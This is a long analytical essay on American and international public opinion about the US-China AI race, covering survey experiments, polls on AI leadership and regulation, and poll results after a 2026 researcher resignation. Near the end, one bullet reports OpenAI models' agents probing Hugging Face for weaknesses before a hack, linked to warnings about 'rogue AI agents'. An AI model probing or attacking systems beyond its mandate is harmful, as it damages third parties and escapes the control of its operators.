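All participants first read that, according to leading analysts, an "AI arms race" was beginning. The United States and China were investing billions of dollars in AI for uses such as surveillance, autonomous weapons, cyber operations and propaganda. A control group of 510 read nothing else, while three other groups of about 500 each also read a short news article.

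One article in favour of staying ahead of China reported that some military and technology leaders wanted the government to invest much more in AI and to work with American companies. It quoted a leaked memo, credited to a senior National Security Council official, that compared China's efforts to the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb.

Another argument, about the risk of war, was that both countries might rush to deploy military AI they did not understand or could not control, which could lead to catastrophic accidents. It ended with Elon Musk's warning that national competition for AI superiority was the most likely cause of a third world war.

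The common humanity article repeated that warning about accidents word for word, but replaced Musk with the physicist Stephen Hawking. Hawking said that AI could be the worst event in the history of civilisation, but also that researchers "can create AI for the good of the world".

Participants then rated two statements. The first was that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this made the arms race worse. The second was that the country should work hard to cooperate with China to avoid the dangers of a race, even if this meant giving up some American advantages.

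The scale ran from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The table gives average scores calculated from the published answers, following Zhang and Dafoe's rule of counting each "don't know" as the overall average.

| Article | Invest more in military AI | Cooperate with China |
|---|---|---|
| None (control group) | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| Stay ahead | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| Risk of war | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| Common humanity | 0.60 | 0.60 |

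Participants on average mildly supported both military investment and cooperation, whatever they had read. The only statistically significant difference from the control group was lower support for military investment among those who read the article about the risk of war.

The article about staying ahead did not increase support for investment either. One reason may be that everyone, including the control group, had already read that China was investing billions in an arms race. The experiment can therefore show what each article added to the race message, but not the effect of that message itself.

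### What fell by 27%

Zhang and Dafoe report that the article about the risk of war reduced agreement with military investment by 27%. A reader might think that support fell by 27 percentage points, or that about a quarter of supporters changed their minds. In fact, the figure matches the fall in the average score as a share of the control group's score:

(0.613 − 0.446) / 0.613 ≈ 27%.

This percentage depends on how the researchers numbered the answers. If they had numbered the same five answers from 1 to 5, the averages would have been 3.61 and 3.45, a fall of about 5%. The share who agreed with the statement fell only from 49% to 46%, while the share who disagreed rose from 14% to 20%.

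The standardised effect is about 0.15, roughly half the average for fear appeals in Tannenbaum and colleagues' review. The P value calculated from the published answers is about 0.02, or about 0.1 after correction for the six comparisons with the control group. This is some evidence, though not strong, that a warning about war can weaken support for an arms build-up.

It is also unclear which part of the article had the effect. The common humanity article contained the same warning about accidents and left support for investment almost unchanged, so that warning cannot be the whole explanation. Musk may have been more persuasive because he blamed competition between countries, whereas Hawking blamed AI and ended on a hopeful note. Readers may also have responded to Musk himself. Because the messenger and the argument changed together in all three articles, researchers would have to credit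 the same words to different people to separate their effects.

### Wanting to invest and to cooperate

The correlation between people's answers to the two statements was −0.05, so knowing how strongly someone favoured investment barely helps predict how strongly they favoured cooperation. Zhang and Dafoe infer that many people do not see the two policies as mutually exclusive.

The correlation was −0.06 in the control group and −0.12 among people who had read about the risk of war, according to the appendix published by the Center for the Governance of AI, the Oxford research group that ran the survey. Zhang and Dafoe say the people who had read about war were more likely to see a conflict between the policies, but with about 500 people in each group, a difference of 0.06 could easily be due to chance.

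Another of their figures is hard to reconcile with the correlation. They say that 29% of the people who favoured cooperation also favoured investment. If the two answers were unrelated, the share should have been about 48%, the level of support for investment in the whole sample. A share of 29% would mean that supporters of cooperation were much less likely than other people to favour investment, which would make the correlation clearly negative.

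Some survey participants may have seen a conflict even if the correlation is near zero. Others tend to agree with whatever statement they read, which pushes the correlation upwards and could hide that conflict.

Zhang and Dafoe conclude that anyone who warns about an arms race has to spell out how military investment makes cooperation less likely. They suggest testing opinion articles or videos that do this. The idea is sensible, but their experiment did not test it, because none of the three articles made that point. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* describes an April 2026 survey in which most American voters, when forced to choose, preferred stricter safety rules even if China might take the lead. That question concerned the trade-off between safety rules and leadership, rather than the one between military investment and cooperation.

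People also need to think that cooperation is possible. In another part of the 2018 survey, participants on average put the chance that the two countries could cooperate at 48% for making AI safe and aligned with human values, and at 40% for preventing surveillance that violates privacy. An article that explained the trade-off but gave no reason to expect Chinese restraint might persuade readers that the trade-off exists and that America should invest.

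The survey is also old. It dates from June 2018, more than four years before ChatGPT's release, and most participants had probably never used a system that could hold a conversation. Musk has since become a partisan figure, so the same quotation might now shift Democrats' and Republicans' views in different directions.

### Few later tests

Researchers seem to have done very little to follow up this experiment. No one appears to have run a large randomised test of the "race to the bottom" argument, that competition makes companies and countries cut corners on safety. Arguments about the race also appear not to have been tested on a representative sample in China or Europe.

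The LessWrong post *conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates* describes a pilot test on 42 people from a channel for the forum's readers. About half were randomly assigned to first imagine being the American president and learning that a Chinese AI had begun rapidly improving itself and would soon control China's military, then decide whether to order a military strike. Of that group, 38% ordered one.

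All participants estimated the chances of four kinds of cooperation between the two countries over the next 100 years. Those who had read the scenario gave higher estimates for all four than the control group did. For example, they put the chance of mutual inspections of AI laboratories at 28%, compared with 23%. A combined test gave a P value of 0.040, which is weak evidence with so few participants, all from an unusual audience. Expecting cooperation is also different from supporting it.

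Larger studies have asked about treaties without testing whether particular arguments change people's minds. Voice of the People's *Artificial Intelligence* reports a February 2024 survey in which Americans read arguments for and against two treaties, both with international inspections, before giving their opinions. Support was 81% for a treaty banning weapons that can fire without a human decision, and 77% for one regulating large-scale AI programs, including 71% of Republicans.

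Majorities in both parties found the arguments on each side convincing, although the arguments for the treaties did better. Many people evidently find the objections convincing and still want a treaty. But the survey reports no control group, so it can't show whether the arguments had any effect. The proposals also did not name China, and support might be lower if people had to picture Chinese officials inspecting American laboratories.

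In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) provide evidence from China and Europe. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries, with at least 2,000 in each. Participants chose between pairs of invented plans for regulating AI. The plans varied in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international. Comparing many choices shows how much each feature matters to people.

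Across the seven countries, people chose plans that prioritized safety 12 percentage points more often than plans that prioritized innovation. The preference for international over national rules was about a quarter as large, although it was stronger for AI in warfare. Participants in Germany, Britain, Brazil, India and South Africa preferred international rules. Americans had no clear preference, and Chinese participants preferred national rules.

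Participants read about the benefits and risks of AI but not about an arms race, so their answers show the preferences a campaign for cooperation would start from. The answers suggest that such a campaign would find less support for international rules in the United States and China than in the other five countries, although the American and Chinese governments would both have to sign any treaty to stop the race.

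## The official message that a country must win the AI race

American officials mostly tell the public that the country has to win the AI race. This message is itself a warning about falling behind China, and it usually comes with a remedy, such as more spending or fewer rules. In January 2025 Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, bought a full-page ad in the *Washington Post* to tell the new president that "America Must Win the AI War."

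### How the message became policy

American fears of losing an AI race date from 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how companies soon began to use these fears. In 2018, when senators questioned Mark Zuckerberg after a scandal over Facebook users' data, he warned them that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead.

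In 2021 the National Security Commission on AI, chaired by Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, issued an influential official version of this message. It said that China's "plans, resources and progress should concern all Americans". It called for the Pentagon to spend five times as much on AI and for tighter export controls on chipmaking equipment. In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips.

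The Trump administration kept the message but changed the policy. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 opens by describing the country as racing other nations for "global dominance" in AI. The plan favours removing regulations, discouraging states from passing their own AI laws and spreading American technology around the world. Biden's officials had tried to win by keeping chips from China. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser at the time, thought it better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to develop its own chips. Voters can therefore agree that America must win without supporting any particular policy.

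### Defenders and critics

Defenders of the message think the winner will gain lasting power over everyone else. The investor Marc Andreessen called Chinese global dominance the greatest risk of AI. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who also warns about AI's dangers, has said China could overtake the United States economically and militarily if it builds powerful AI first. Sacks has used the race to argue against making companies get official approval for new models, as drug makers must. Under such a system, he said, "I think we could lose this AI race to China" (quoted in *People around the world see a winner on AI*, 2026).

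Some critics question the companies' motives, though a company can profit from a warning that is true. The AI Now Institute (2025), a research group critical of the industry, wrote that the idea of an AI race had grown from "a sporadic talking point" into an institutional position. It accuses industry of using the idea cynically to resist antitrust law, and says it also features in campaigns against privacy rules and for public money. When the Trump administration asked for comments on its AI plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and gave beating China as a reason to relax copyright limits on training data.

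Other critics dispute the facts. As Transformer points out, China's main national AI strategy does not mention artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most mental work. It concentrates on spreading existing AI through the economy. The government has also not pooled the country's computing power in one large project. However, the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI, and Chinese companies may spend less than American ones partly because they cannot get enough advanced chips. China could also gain a military advantage without AGI. Corvino and Li (2024), in *Survey*, note that it is already building AI into its air defences. The critics have good grounds for disputing that Beijing is racing to build AGI first, but weaker grounds for disputing that there is a rivalry.

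People in China also hear the message. Samm Sacks, of the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai when the Action Plan came out. A Chinese participant there said the plan's opening line made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety rules. One remark is weak evidence, but it fits critics' fear that each side's talk of a race will persuade the other to race.

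### How much Americans want to lead

RAND, a research organisation that advises the government, surveyed 2,000 adults in March and April 2025 and weighted the answers to represent the population. It asked them to rate how important it was for the United States to be the world leader in AI, from 0 (unimportant) to 10 (critical to the national interest). The most common answer was 10, which 37% chose, and 72% chose 6 or more. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) describes the answer to whether the public sees AI as a competition the country must win as "a resounding yes".

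That is a little strong, because a 6 is only one point above the middle of the scale. The average answer was about 7.3, and 56% chose 8 or more.

Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports a more recent survey of 3,488 adults, conducted in late June 2026. It found that 43% considered American leadership in developing AI extremely or very important, 34% considered it somewhat important, and 22% said it was not too important or not important at all. The 43% can't be compared directly with RAND's 72%, because the two surveys offered different answer choices. Someone who gave RAND a 6 might well tell Pew "somewhat important", and 77% of Pew's participants said at least that. One of the two organisations would have to repeat its own question to find out whether the attitude has weakened.

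Pew also asked which country was more advanced. China was named by 36% of people and the United States by 12%, while 18% thought they were about equal and 33% were not sure. The people most likely to think the United States is behind are not the ones who care most about it leading.

| Group | China is more advanced | US leadership is extremely or very important |
|---|---|---|
| Republicans and those who lean Republican | 30% | 54% |
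| Democrats and those who lean Democratic | 43% | 34% |
| Men | 31% | 50% |
| Women | 41% | 36% |

Group averages can't show what any one person thinks, but they suggest why news of Chinese progress might not alarm everyone. A Democrat who already believes China is ahead but doesn't think it matters much would learn little from another warning about falling behind. Views differ even more by age than by party. Among people aged 65 and over, 56% called leadership in AI extremely or very important, compared with 26% of those under 30.

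### Is it really about China?

Americans might want to lead because they fear China or because they want the technology's benefits. RAND also asked how concerned people would be if China became the world leader. The answers were almost the same, with 38% choosing 10 and 72% choosing 6 or more.

The researchers adjusted for sex, education and age and found that people who said they knew more about AI thought American leadership was more important, but were not noticeably more or less concerned about Chinese leadership. RAND infers that many Americans want their country to lead because they see an opportunity in AI, and that their worry about China comes from a broader rivalry.

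The data don't fully support the inference. Familiarity may explain why one person gives a 9 and another a 6, but it can't show what affects both ratings equally. If fear of China raised everyone's rating by three points, the comparison would not detect it, because the difference between familiar and unfamiliar people would stay the same.

The two ratings are also closely related. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026), a second paper on the same survey, reports a correlation of 0.56, which means that one rating accounts for about 31% (0.56 squared) of the variation in the other. Rivalry and the wish to lead therefore overlap a good deal, but they are not the same attitude. An experiment could separate them better by asking half the participants about American leadership before mentioning China, and the other half afterwards.

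Americans' worry about China does not always affect what they do. RAND notes that the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek became the most downloaded app in both major American app stores after its release in January 2025.

### Leading, or having stricter rules

Most of the 2,702 registered voters in the April 2026 survey by Change Research preferred stricter AI rules even if China might take the lead. More Republicans supported regulation than opposed it, despite that risk.

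The AI Policy Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for a more cautious approach to AI, had found something similar in June 2024. It polled 1,040 Americans and gave the results to TIME. The table shows the questions side by side.

| Poll | What the question asked | Cost mentioned | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, spring 2025 | How important it is that the US "be the world leader in AI development and use" | None | 72% chose 6 or more out of 10 |
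| Pew Research Center, June 2026 | How important it is for the US to be the world's leader in developing AI | None | 43% said extremely or very important |
| Change Research, March 2025 | Whether to have stricter rules at home | American companies might be less competitive | Majority for stricter rules |
| Change Research, April 2026 | Whether to have stricter rules | China might take the lead | Majority for stricter rules |
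| AI Policy Institute, June 2024 | A "careful controlled approach", or going as fast as possible to be first | Not being first | 75% of Democrats and 75% of Republicans chose the careful approach |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2024 | Use America's advantage to stop any country building powerful AI, or build it fast to outpace China | Giving up the attempt to outpace China | 50% chose to stop it, 23% to outpace China |

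RAND and Pew asked how much people value leadership in AI, while the other two asked what people would give up for it. These questions can get different answers because a person can rate two things highly and still have to choose between them, as with ratings of different dangers.

RAND's own survey shows that many Americans value both American leadership in AI and safety monitoring. It also asked how important it was to monitor the most capable AI systems for safety and have a responsible body oversee them, and 78% chose 6 or more. Since 72% rated American leadership that highly, at least 50% must have rated both at 6 or more. More people gave a 10 to monitoring (48%) than to leadership (37%). In a March 2025 Change Research survey, most voters likewise wanted to keep America's lead, slow China's progress and have stricter rules at home.

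So there is no real contradiction, but the trade-off questions don't prove that voters would accept defeat. Change Research asked about possibly losing the lead, and people might answer differently if the loss were certain. Some voters may not believe that rules would slow American companies enough to matter. Others may think America has no lead to lose. Only 12% of Pew's participants thought it was ahead.

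The AI Policy Institute's wording also made caution easy to choose. One question described the careful approach as keeping dangerous tools from terrorists and foreign adversaries, which gave voters hostile to China a reason to pick it. In the other question, the cautious option stopped every country, including China, from building powerful AI. The same poll found that 63% wanted to ban exports of powerful models to potential adversaries such as China. Many of the voters who rejected an unrestrained race were still tough on China.

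A poll from March 2026 is weaker evidence. Jones (2026), in *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds*, reported that more people supported safety rules than thought it important for America to lead China in technology. But the poll didn't ask people to choose between the two, and a coalition of creative organisations that wants stronger copyright protection paid for it.

Some people close to the administration accept that the race message has not persuaded Republican voters to go without AI regulation. Dean Ball, the lead author of the AI Action Plan, said in POLITICO's *Poll* (2026) that Republican voters were "not buying this idea that no regulation is the optimal outcome". The Institute for Family Studies' *Trump Voters in Red States Oppose AI Accelerationism* found that Trump voters in Republican states were more supportive of candidates who would regulate AI companies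 and hold them liable for harm. The race message may influence officials more than voters.

### Whom Americans would trust

A voter who wants both leadership and oversight still has to decide who should oversee AI. RAND asked its 2,000 participants whom they would trust most to "manage and operate" increasingly capable AI systems. The options were the US government, a foreign government, private firms, a partnership between government and companies, a partnership of several countries, no oversight or "none of the above".

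The most common answer was "none of the above". Among people who chose an arrangement, more than half picked one of the two partnerships. Sargent and colleagues interpret "none of the above" as a lack of opinion, but it could also reflect distrust. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for stricter control of AI, one in five adults said they trusted nobody for guidance on AI safety. Most participants in the Blue Rose survey also distrusted leaders' assurances about jobs.

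Concern about China pushed people towards American institutions. Sargent and colleagues estimated how each attitude changed the odds of choosing an arrangement rather than "none of the above", where the odds are the chance of one answer divided by the chance of the other. Each extra point of concern about Chinese leadership multiplied the odds of choosing the US government by

e^0.135 ≈ 1.14.

Over the full ten points of the scale, this multiplies the odds by e^1.35 ≈ 3.9. Someone who was extremely worried about China had almost four times the odds of someone who was not worried at all, if their other answers and backgrounds were the same. Concern about China had no clear effect on the odds of choosing a partnership of several countries, but caring about monitoring multiplied those odds by about 8 over the full scale.

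Sargent and colleagues conclude that valuing monitoring makes people more favourable to multinational control even if they see AI as a national competition. Their model doesn't test this, because it estimates a single effect of valuing monitoring for everyone. The effect may be large among people who are relaxed about China and close to zero among those who fear China. The question is also ambiguous, because it could refer to running an AI system or to regulating one.

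Distrust of the government on AI is not new. In the 2018 survey that included the arms-race experiment, GovAI (2019) found that Americans trusted the military and universities most to build AI, and trusted technology companies and non-governmental organisations more than the government to manage it.

### Trust around the world

In spring 2025, the polling firm Ipsos asked 23,216 adults in 30 countries whether they trusted their own government to regulate AI responsibly. On average, 54% said they did, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. Trust was highest in Singapore, at 81%, and lowest in the United States, at 31%.

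The American figure depends on the wording. When Pew asked Americans that same spring whether they trusted their country to regulate AI effectively, 44% said they did and 47% said they did not. Across the 25 countries Pew surveyed, a median of 53% trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively, compared with 37% for the United States and 27% for China. These results are awkward for American officials who say that their country should set the world's standard for safe AI.

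Americans who trust their government are keener to let it regulate AI, according to the 2023 survey in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*. But countries with higher trust in government seem to show less support for regulation. The table combines the Ipsos figures with the later survey by Lundgren and Tallberg, who asked people how far they agreed that AI requires regulation.

| Country | Trusts its government to regulate AI | Support for regulating AI |
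|---|---|---|
| United States | 31% | Among the highest |
| Britain | 39% | Among the highest |
| Brazil | 48% | Somewhat lower |
| Germany | 49% | Somewhat lower |
| South Africa | 55% | Lowest |
| India | 65% | Lowest |

Six countries are too few to establish a general pattern, and they differ in many other ways. In Lundgren and Tallberg's survey, people who saw AI as a high risk were more supportive of regulation, so Americans and Britons may want rules because they are more worried about AI, whatever they think of their governments. Still, the table is a reason not to assume that a public that distrusts its government will reject regulation. Lundgren and Tallberg also found no significant link between trusting technology firms and supporting regulation.

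China was the seventh country in their survey, and support for regulation there was also among the highest. The Ipsos figures on trust in government do not cover China, so the comparison leaves out the other side of the supposed race.

Corvino and Li's April 2024 survey of 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking, China's two leading universities, offers a partial view of Chinese opinion. Four in five thought AI would do more good than harm, and 85% wanted the government to regulate it, so most evidently held both views. Semafor's *China’s trust of AI is higher than the US’* (2025) reports another survey, in which 54% of people in China embraced greater use of AI, compared with 17% in the United States.

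About 61% of the students disagreed that AI "will be developed safely without cooperation" between China and the United States, and 26% agreed. Corvino and Li take this as support for cooperation, but a student who expected AI to be unsafe whatever the two countries did would also have disagreed.

These students are far from typical of China, and they may not have felt free to say what they thought. They gave their WeChat account names to be paid, and the majority answers on regulation and cooperation matched the government's position. Corvino and Li acknowledge all of this. They did not ask whether China should lead the world in AI, so the students' support for a race cannot be compared with that of RAND's or Pew's participants.

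### Does trust make the message work?

In the United States, trust in the government and support for its race message seem to go together. In a March 2025 Pew survey cited by The Next Web (2026), 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats had at least some trust in the country to regulate AI. In 2026, similar shares (54% and 34%) called American leadership in AI extremely or very important.

Republicans may believe the warning because they trust the president who gives it, or they may already have been more worried about China or more attached to national leadership in any field. Polls can't separate these explanations. If trust in the president matters most, the gap between the parties should shrink or reverse under a Democratic president who repeats the message, though many other things would change at the same time.

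An experiment that randomly varied who delivered the race message would be much better evidence, but nobody appears to have done one. In Zhang and Dafoe's arms-race experiment, the argument changed along with the person quoted. The Boston College experiments compared government bodies with other groups, but as supporters of policies and products, not as sources of a warning about China.

The closest experiment on a message about AI is by Brodeur and colleagues, on energy use. Crediting the message to a scientist instead of a news article made a statistically significant difference only to people's preference for a refrigerator with AI, and with so many outcomes measured, one such result could easily be due to chance. The source may matter more when a president talks about rivalry with China, because presidents divide Americans more than scientists and journalists do, and the subject is more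 partisan than energy use.

A suitable test would show everyone the same short warning that America must win the race, and randomly credit it to the White House, a general, a university researcher or the head of an AI company. A control group would see no warning. Participants would then say whether they supported looser rules for AI companies. If about half of them did, an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference between two sources would require about

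2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25 / 0.05² ≈ 1,570

people per group, or nearly 8,000 in all.

Even that would not isolate the effect of trust, because a general also seems to know more about weapons than a company head does. Researchers could isolate it better by keeping the source the same and telling a random half of the participants a fact that might lower their trust in that source. For Scale AI, they could mention that the company won a $249 million contract from the Department of Defense in 2022.

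## The public warnings of September 2026 and the polls that followed

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher at Anthropic, quit the industry on 8 September 2026, which made his warning about it harder to dismiss as a sales pitch. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, working on pretraining, the first stage of building a language model. "They are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives," he wrote of the two companies, as Stanciuc reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026). He thought their safety work was inadequate, though he did not call it fake. His reason was that researchers who see the hazards carry on because they believe a competitor will move faster if they stop.

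The next day Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), replied that Coxon was correct. His own estimate of the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade was more than 10%. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence, and was not clearly on track to have one.

News outlets quickly reported the figure. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) kept the "more than", while the headline of Maxwell's *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’* (2026) dropped it. Maxwell's article did say that Hubinger considered current risks low. The National's *'AI could kill us all'* (2026), a Bloomberg report, described Coxon's post as the latest in a series of increasingly dire warnings from inside the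 industry, so the public had heard such warnings before September.

Coxon's post was alarmist and offered no remedy. Hubinger stated his uncertainty as a probability, but the only thing he said about remedies was that his company didn't have one. Witte would have advised against warning people without offering a remedy.

Other messages followed within days, according to *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (SmarterArticles, 2026). On 11 September President Trump said that he had no concerns about extinction but worried about failing to "win AI". On 12 September Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay in favour of deliberately slowing the growth of AI's capabilities, and Elon Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed it. Coxon told the BBC that disaster might be two years away in the worst case, or six months to a year in one scenario. People polled after that weekend could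 have heard a warning, a proposed remedy and a presidential denial. Few experiments on AI messages have exposed participants to so many competing claims.

### What people told the pollsters

The first large poll was Politico's, for which Public First questioned 2,064 American adults online from 13 to 15 September, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). Two more polls followed later that month. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reported one conducted for the Economist, and Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported a national survey. In October the AP-NORC Center published the result that Scripps News reported in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026).

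| Poll | Date | What it asked about | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politico | 13–15 September | The risk that advanced AI will destroy humanity | 17% almost certain, 20% significant, 26% moderate |
| Politico | 13–15 September | Pausing AI development or continuing it | 48% pause, 31% continue |
| Economist/YouGov | 18–21 September | How serious the risks of AI are | "Very serious" for 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans |
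| Quinnipiac | Released 30 September | Concern that future AI "could potentially threaten human survival" | 38% very concerned, 35% somewhat concerned |
| Quinnipiac | Released 30 September | Making AI companies meet independent safety standards, even if it slows development | 86% support, 9% oppose |
| AP-NORC | Published 8 October | The pace of AI development | 64% "too fast" |

The three Politico risk levels add up to 63%. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) presented this as the share of people who are afraid, but someone can call a risk moderate without feeling much fear. Majorities of both Kamala Harris's 2024 voters (70%) and Donald Trump's (60%) saw at least a moderate risk.

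Politico's stated margin of error, 2.2 points, is probably too small. It is the margin for a simple random sample of 2,064 people. CBS News (2026) polled the same number of adults in May and gave a margin of 2.7 points, probably because it accounted for weighting. Pollsters count some people's answers more heavily to make the sample match the population, which makes the results less precise than the number of participants suggests. The larger margin would not change any of Politico's main results, but it matters when comparing polls.

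The 48% support for a pause in Politico's poll also depends on the choices people had. When Quinnipiac offered four options on the pace of development, 47% wanted companies to slow down, and only 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety. Many of the people who told Politico they wanted a pause might have preferred a slowdown. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports a poll with a similar result. Most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, but they wanted to slow development rather than end it.

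In Quinnipiac's poll, 52% of participants were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, while 33% were more concerned about AI agents doing harm on their own, which was Coxon's and Hubinger's main worry. This fits the earlier finding that messages about weapons did better than messages about extinction.

The polls also give some idea of whether people took the warnings for marketing. About half of Politico's participants thought that AI leaders who say the technology could kill humanity believe it, while 26% thought they say it to make their products look powerful. Yet 74% of Quinnipiac's participants had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Evidently many people distrust these leaders but still think they are sincere about this danger. Politico asked about industry leaders as a group, so its results don't show whether people find researchers who resign more believable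 than chief executives.

### How the wording moves the numbers

Several polls have asked about the end of humanity, with very different results.

| Poll | Date | Question | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo News/YouGov | October 2025 | How likely AI is to destroy humanity | 53% somewhat or very likely |
| The Argument | 29 May–3 June 2026 | Whether humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% likely |
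| Politico | 13–15 September 2026 | How great the risk is that AI will destroy humanity | 63% at least moderate |
| Quinnipiac | September 2026 | Concern that AI could potentially threaten human survival | 73% at least somewhat concerned |

The questions set different thresholds, which explains these figures better than a change in opinion would. Fear would have had to halve in eight months and then more than double in four. Take someone who agrees with Hubinger and puts the chance of extinction at 12%. She would tell The Argument, a political magazine, that extinction is not likely. She might tell Politico that the risk is moderate, and would surely tell Quinnipiac that she is concerned about something that "could potentially" happen. The Argument polled registered voters and the others polled adults, but that difference is unlikely to explain a gap this wide.

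Answers to general questions about AI also depend on how the question is asked. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys for the website Our World in Data. Pew asked whether people were more concerned than excited about AI, more excited than concerned, or equally both. 52% were more concerned, 9% were more excited, and 37% chose the middle answer. Quinnipiac asked in March whether AI would do more good or more harm in people's daily lives and offered no middle answer, and 34% expected more good. A campaigner could therefore accurately report that negative views outnumber positive ones by almost six to one, using Pew's survey, or by about three to two, using Quinnipiac's.

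But in all five surveys, more people were negative than positive. From 9 to 13 October, Ipsos asked 2,545 people about AI's effect on society, and 17% called AI "extremely bad" while 2% called it "extremely good".

Roser included only surveys that recruit people at random, not polls of online panels that anyone can join. In one of these opt-in polls, one in five Americans under 30 agreed with a statement calling the Holocaust a myth. Pew then put the same statement to a randomly recruited panel, and only 3% agreed. Careless respondents can inflate the share who choose a rare answer, which is a reason for caution about YouGov's figures. The same caution applies to the 17% who told Politico that AI is almost certain to destroy humanity, if Public First recruited its participants in a similar way.

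Four of Roser's five surveys took place before Coxon resigned, so the September warnings cannot have caused most of the negative opinion he describes.

### Did the warnings cause the concern?

A SmarterArticles essay argues that the warnings changed people's minds and that "the belief rose on cue". It compares Yahoo's 53% from October 2025 with Politico's 63%, but the two polls' questions had different thresholds. Pew and Quinnipiac have each asked some of the same questions more than once, which allows a fairer comparison.

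| Question | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI (Pew) | 37%, November 2021 | 52%, June 2026 |
| AI will do more harm than good in education (Quinnipiac) | 54%, April 2025 | 64%, March 2026 |
| Government is not doing enough to regulate AI (Quinnipiac) | 69%, April 2025 | 74%, March 2026 |
| AI will do more harm than good in day-to-day life (Quinnipiac) | 55%, March 2026 | 53%, September 2026 |

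The figures on education and regulation come from trend tables in Quinnipiac University Poll (2026). Pew's question had a slightly different introduction in 2021, so that comparison is slightly less exact than the others.

Only the question about day-to-day life was asked both before and after the warnings, and the answers hardly changed. The difference was −2 points. If the September sample was about as large as March's, which had 1,397 people, and weighting widened the margin of error as much as it did for CBS News, the interval around that difference runs from about −6.6 to 2.6 points, so a rise of more than three points is unlikely.

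By contrast, opinion had changed a good deal in the year before. Bloomberg Law's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reported that the March figure of 55% was an 11% increase since April 2025, which probably means 11 percentage points. Gallup (2026) found in May that Americans' attitudes towards AI had worsened after two years of improvement, most sharply among young adults.

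This is fairly good evidence that the warnings did not make Americans gloomier about AI in general, but weaker evidence about their fear of extinction. A man who uses a chatbot to plan his meals might expect AI to improve his daily life and still have become more afraid, since 8 September, that it will kill him. Quinnipiac could have detected that change only if it had also asked its question about human survival in March. Yahoo and Politico could still repeat their own questions, but the results would now also reflect everything else that has happened since.

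YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about this possibility in 2023, compared with 61% and 44% in September 2026. The polls are too far apart to attribute the rise among liberals to one week of news. If the warnings had persuaded everyone who heard them, conservatives should have become more concerned too.

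Party politics may explain more of the change. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026) reports that in late 2024, 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans had confidence in AI to act in the public interest. By August 2026 the figures had nearly reversed, to 44% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans, while overall confidence barely moved. This happened before Coxon resigned. Trump's dismissal of the danger may since have kept Republicans from following Democrats, but no poll has tested this.

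A fear survey published on 20 October can't show whether the September warnings made Americans more afraid of AI, because people answered it in the spring. Marketplace's *Americans increasingly fear AI, new survey finds* (2026) describes the survey, which Chapman University in California uses to compile an annual list of American fears. Fears about AI were in the top ten for the first time. AI "harming the political process" came third, behind corrupt officials and another world war, and AI "hurting the economy" came seventh.

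Even a clear rise in September would have had several possible causes:

- The OpenAI models' attack on Hugging Face was back in the news. On 16 September, the day Politico published its poll, The Express Tribune reported that the company's agents had probed Hugging Face for weaknesses two months before the hack.
- Many people already expected AI to cost jobs. In the CBS News poll in May, 65% thought it would reduce the number available, and 18% thought it would increase it.
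- Opposition to data centres was hardening in both parties, according to Marketplace.
- The heads of the largest AI companies had just called for a slowdown, which may have alarmed people more than a resignation by someone they had never heard of.

Quinnipiac introduced its results as following "recent warnings about rogue AI agents", a phrase that could refer to the hacking incident at least as plausibly as to Coxon.

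YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* linked growing concern in Britain to the week's warnings. The timing fits, but Britons had also seen the same other news as Americans, which may have contributed to their concern.

A survey already under way on 8 September would give better evidence. Researchers could compare people who happened to answer just before the resignation with people who answered just after it. Few other influences on opinion would change in so short a time. The two groups could still differ, because people who answer promptly differ somewhat from those who need reminders, but researchers could adjust for some of that. With 700 people in each group, they could reliably detect a rise of about eight percentage points in the share who think extinction likely.

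### What the concern led to

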